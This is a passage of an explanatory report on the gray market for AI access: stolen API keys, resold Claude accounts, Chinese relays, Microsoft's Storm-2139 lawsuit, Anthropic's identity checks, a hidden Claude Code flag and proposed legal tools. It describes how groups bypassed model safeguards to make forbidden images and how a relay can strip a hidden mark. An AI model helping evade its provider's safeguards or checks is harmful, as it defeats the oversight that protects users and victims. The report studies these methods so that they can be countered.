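A bought account also hides the criminal's identity from the provider, because it is in another person's name. According to Paubox, researchers found that stolen accounts let criminals hide among ordinary customers. This anonymity can be worth more than the discount. In a demonstration described by Kasada, an AI model defeated a commercial software-licensing system in under five hours, using $3.88 of API credit. At the usual Chinese relay price, the same work would cost 54 cents. Few criminals would risk dealing with an unreliable seller to save $3.34,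 but some would do it to keep their own name and payment card out of the provider's records.

For heavy users, the savings alone are a good reason to buy access. An agent that scans thousands of machines may make hundreds of requests for each one, and an operator using stolen keys pays for none of those requests.

The provider can read every request on a bought account, so a criminal has more reason to use an open-weight model as the work becomes more obviously illegal. Many will probably use both, with a cheap ChatGPT or Claude account for ordinary writing and programming and an open-weight model for requests that ChatGPT or Claude refuses.

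## 2025 and 2026, attempts to close the market

Sellers get AI access through theft, fake sign-ups, or the resale of accounts that somebody opened and paid for. Since the end of 2024, providers and security companies have tried to cut off all three, but most measures work against only one or two.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the lawsuit as a trademark case.

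Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group with three roles. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and "users" made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The group collected keys that Microsoft's customers had left publicly exposed. It also altered the AI services to get round their safeguards, and gave buyers detailed instructions for making forbidden images.

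The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and unsealed the case in January 2025. Members then began guessing whom Microsoft had identified and blaming one another. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others wrote to the lawyers to inform on fellow members. One anonymous email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, about four times as many as Poison Claude had in 2026, but nobody has confirmed that number.

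In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. In its proposed amended complaint, Microsoft alleged that the Iranian defendant controlled stolen Azure keys, a website and the source code of a tool. If so, one person was involved in several jobs that different people usually do in this trade.

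Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to police in several countries. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its past operations, says that the seizures cut off the group's revenue, but mentions no judgment, arrest or conviction. It does report prison sentences in Egypt for members of a phishing group that Microsoft disrupted a month before it sued Storm-2139, so it would probably also have mentioned any convictions in the Storm-2139 case.

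The lawsuit disrupted resale by only one group, and it could not stop customers from leaving keys in public code. In February 2025, Sysdig reported more than 20 proxies selling or sharing stolen access, though it may have found some of them before the seizure.

Microsoft has also tried to stop theft. In May 2025, it worked with the US Department of Justice, Europol and others to seize about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma, an infostealer that had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers since March. Criminals could still use other infostealers. Microsoft took legal action over one of these, StealC, in June 2026, and in August somebody on Telegram was still giving away stealer logs from thousands of computers.

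The best measurement of a seizure's effect comes from Microsoft's action against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft began seizing the group's infrastructure in 2023, and says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent. These were not AI accounts, and Microsoft doesn't say how long the fall lasted. Still, the fall suggests that a single supplier can account for a large part of a market, and that removing one can matter more than closing many small shops.

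### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed Claude to most foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a rule about ownership does little to stop somebody who signs up under a false name. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore began to ask some users to prove who they were. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains the procedure:

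1. Claude shows a request for verification when the user tries to use certain features, or when a routine check selects the account.
2. The user photographs a physical identity document issued by a government, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie.
3. Persona, a company that specialises in these checks, examines the pictures.
4. A user who fails can try again several times, then ask Anthropic to look at the case.

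Somebody who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

The checks work mainly against fake sign-ups. Software can open thousands of email accounts, but each verified Claude account needs an identity document and a selfie. The checks may also stop some thieves, because a person using a stolen session cannot supply the owner's selfie if Anthropic asks for one. They do much less against an owner who passes the check and then sells access.

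The ID checks also apply only to the accounts that Anthropic selects. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic has not said what share of users it selects. Qian, who used Claude from mainland China, never had to verify anything.

Qian also raises the main objection to the checks, that every control has created a business for people who can defeat it. Phone checks brought services that rent out foreign numbers, and identity checks have brought forged documents and AI-generated faces. If the provider gets better at spotting fakes, middlemen can travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people to pass the check. Qian bases this last point on informal conversations and desk research, but it has a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to confirm that each user is a different person.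 The project led to a black market in scans from Cambodia and Kenya, at under $30 each.

The thousands of Russian offers of verified Claude accounts are further evidence that Qian is right about the response. But a control can make a trade less profitable without stopping it.

### What a $30 identity does to a relay's profits

Suppose a relay buys a $200 Claude plan that supplies $2,000 worth of tokens a month at official prices, and sells them for 14 cents on the dollar. It takes in $280, for a profit of $80. If it also has to buy an identity for $30, its profit falls to $50, and the account has to last about 25 days to break even instead of 21. The plan could still be profitable, but opening accounts for Anthropic's $5 free credit would not be, because the identity would cost six times as much as the credit is worth.

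Selling cheap single accounts would also become less profitable. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* finding that resellers offered $100 monthly subscriptions for as little as $12. A seller at that price would need three monthly payments to cover the cost of the identity.

Banning accounts faster would hurt resellers more than making identities more expensive. If Anthropic banned the account in the first example after ten days, the relay would have taken in about $93 and lost $107, even without paying for an identity. The checks would therefore be most useful if they helped Anthropic recognise when one person is behind several accounts and ban all of those accounts together. A reseller can get a new email address in seconds but needs longer to find another face for the checks. Anthropic does not say whether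 it compares faces between accounts, and its promise to use the data only to confirm who somebody is may limit its ability to do so.

The higher price also affects some relays more than others. A relay that pays for its plans loses more than a third of its profit when it buys a $30 identity. A relay that uses stolen cards, which cost $5 to $20 according to eSentire, still keeps at least $230 of the $280. Identity checks could drive out people who merely share subscriptions and leave more of the market to fraudsters.

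### What the checks cost honest users

A user who verifies an account gives Persona a copy of an identity document and often a picture of their face. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example when a user appeals. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data or share it for marketing. The data could still leak in a breach, and users cannot change their faces as they would a leaked password. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Persona's software makes templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data.

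ID Tech Wire reports that the governor of Wisconsin vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 because of similar worries about the privacy risks of collecting documents and biometric data.

Some honest users cannot pass Anthropic's identity checks, which reject expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital licences on a phone. A person waiting for a new passport may therefore have no acceptable document. People in blocked countries have a harder problem, even if they are willing to pay the full price. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, reports that the new checks threatened the workarounds that Chinese start-ups and large technology companies had come to rely on to get round Anthropic's restrictions.

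The people middlemen recruit may be harmed the most. Qian warns that someone who buys a person's face and identity document to verify a Claude account can resell them for use in opening a fraudulent bank account. The person pictured may then have to answer for debts or crimes they know nothing about, in return for what was probably a small payment.

### A hidden check for relays

Identity checks examine the account holder, who may have no connection to the people sending requests through a relay. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes another way Anthropic tried to find those people, using a check it had added to Claude Code by 2 April 2026. The check applied to people who had set the program to send its requests through a proxy.

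The program checked whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones, and whether the proxy's address contained a Chinese domain or the name of a Chinese AI company. It then recorded the result through tiny changes to the sentence that gives the model today's date, such as replacing the apostrophe with a nearly identical character. Users would not notice the changes, but Anthropic could read the result from the text it received.

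A relay normally passes on the text of a request, so a mark hidden in that text survives. The method would stop working once people knew about it, because a relay could remove the mark by restoring the sentence to its usual form.

Independent developers found the code and made it public around the end of June. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said it was an experiment from March, meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the company had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the check for some time. Anthropic promised to remove it in the next day's release.

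The check targeted only resale, and it was not very precise. It would miss a customer who changed the clock, and it could flag a visitor to Shanghai whose American employer routes all AI requests through its own gateway. Belanger quotes the developer known as Thereallo, who thought the check mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Thereallo did not consider the code malicious, but objected that Anthropic could have announced the check and sent the information openly.

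Relays could have defeated an open check much more easily, by deleting the information, but a secret check put more strain on users' trust. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, so its users have to trust that it does only what Anthropic says it does. In early July, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code for work, citing "back-door risks". Anthropic already did not allow Alibaba to use Claude, so it lost little from the ban, but customers elsewhere could read the same reports.

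### The order of 12 June 2026

A US government order soon showed how little a provider knows about its users. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to that model and to Mythos 5. The department acted because officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), not because of resellers.

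Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the order came as a private "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a general rule. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented.

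Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present the episode as a warning about export controls on AI models. The government had reversed the decision by 1 July, when they wrote.

A provider normally sees a user's payment card, phone number and network address, which suggest where the user lives but not their citizenship. A Canadian living in Boston, for example, looks like an American. Anthropic's identity checks would not have solved this problem even if every user had passed one, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't state the holder's nationality.

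A relay makes sorting harder still, because even a complete list of account holders' passports would not show who was sending requests through their accounts. A relay could verify an account with an American's documents and keep using it to serve customers in Shanghai.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but an order covering all foreign nationals would have barred many of the others from the models they had built.

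They argue that blocking access pushes customers towards Chinese models. Their example is Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and how it was advertised. But customers who lose Claude now have alternatives, which limits how much they would pay a relay to get it back.

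### Passkeys and limits on keys

In July 2026, Okta recommended that AI providers require passkeys at sign-up and stop issuing API keys that never expire. Okta sells software for both, so it has a financial interest in the advice.

A passkey replaces a password. When somebody opens an account, their phone or computer creates a pair of linked numbers, gives one to the service and keeps the other secret. At each login the service sends a random message, the device signs it with the secret number, and the service checks the signature with the number it holds. The secret number never reaches the service or a fake login page, so a thief cannot steal it from either, and there is no password to guess. However, a passkey does not protect the session after login, so an infostealer can still copy the session token.

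Okta's main claim is that each passkey is tied to a piece of hardware, which bots cannot supply in bulk, so requiring one at sign-up would make the bot abuse behind services like Poison Claude "economically untenable". Okta has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up frauds it follows, but this is weak evidence because most services let bots sign up without one, giving them little reason to create passkeys.

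The claim about hardware is also too strong. Apple's and Google's password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices, and some other password managers store them purely in software. A provider could accept only passkeys from hardware it recognises, but it would then turn away many ordinary customers. A passkey also doesn't show that the same person has opened 50 other accounts.

Short-lived keys make theft less useful. Instead of sending a permanent API key with every request, a program proves its identity to a login server and receives a key that expires after, for example, an hour, when the program requests another. A thief who finds an expired key in a public file cannot use it. In the version that Okta describes, however, the program proves its identity with a stored secret, and a thief who copies that secret can request new keys until the owner changes it. Some cloud companies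 avoid this weakness by vouching for programs that run on their own machines, so those programs don't need to store a secret.

A company has to set the spending cap on its key high enough for normal use, and if a thief reaches the cap, the company's own software stops working too. Some cloud budgets only send a warning, which may arrive hours late because charges take time to appear.

The table shows the most a thief could spend under each limit at $100,000 a day, roughly the rate in Google's worst cases. The limits are examples.

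| Limit on the stolen key | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| None, and the owner notices after a day | $100,000 |
| A warning that arrives eight hours late | $33,000 |
| A key that expires after an hour | $4,200 |
| A hard cap of $500 | $500, reached in about seven minutes |

A spending cap limits each victim's loss but does less to reduce the supply. A relay with 200 stolen keys, each capped at $500, could still sell $100,000 worth of usage.

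An address limit makes a key fail outside approved network addresses. It is probably the best protection for a program that always runs in one place, but it is much less suitable for employees who work from home and on trains. A thief who has broken into the company's own server may also be able to get around the limit by sending requests from there.

These limits on keys do little about fake sign-ups, because a reseller who opened the account controls all its settings and can renew an expired key, choose the cap and approve the relay's own address. Okta calls permanent keys the "currency of the gray market", but relays with their own accounts could work without them with a little more programming.

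Okta also tried to get Poison Claude shut down. Before publishing its study, it notified Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites and protects them from attack. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site. As of 16 July, Cloudflare had declined to act against another domain, which the service had used to receive customers' requests. The warning may have put off new customers who visited the main site, but it would not affect requests that coding assistants sent to the other domain.

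Okta told Anthropic about the abuse it had found, and told AWS and Google Cloud that resellers were apparently exploiting their credit programmes. Okta reports no response from any of the three. They may have closed some accounts without announcing it, which would be normal, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the warnings had any effect.

### The legal proposals

On 23 November 2026, Feldman and two co-authors argued on the legal website Lawfare that Washington has the tools to go after resellers who sell American AI to China. A Just Security article about distillation proposes using tools of this kind in stages, beginning with existing powers. Most were designed for companies with a name and an address, so they fit the relay trade unevenly:

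| Tool | What it does | Difficulty with relays |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Requires a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to a listed organisation | The provider does not know who is behind the relay |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | Can freeze assets and forbid Americans to deal with the target | The government has to identify the operator |
| Criminal prosecution | Can lead to prison | The suspect may live where US police cannot make an arrest |

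It is also unclear how far export rules cover using a model over the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reports that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and calls this a gap in US controls. If a provider can sell openly to those units, the government would need a different legal argument against a relay that sells to a student in Beijing.

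Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to treat large-scale distillation as theft of intellectual property. According to Belanger, distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies do it too, although copying Claude this way breaks Anthropic's terms. A new law on distillation could apply to a company that buys millions of answers through relays, but it would not apply to a programmer who uses a relay to fix a bug.

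Another Lawfare article, on China's open-source AI, argues that sanctions, export lists and prosecutions restrict supply but cannot change what people want. The same applies to relays, whose customers would still want Claude at a discount after a raid. But phone-number sellers, account farms and wholesalers each supply many relays, and Microsoft's experience with Storm-1152 suggests that investigators would achieve more by pursuing a few of these suppliers than thousands of relays.

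Ordinary fraud and computer-crime laws already cover stolen cards and stolen keys, but prosecutors would often need help from the country where the operator lives. China could close many relays under its own registration rules, but Qian finds that its government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.
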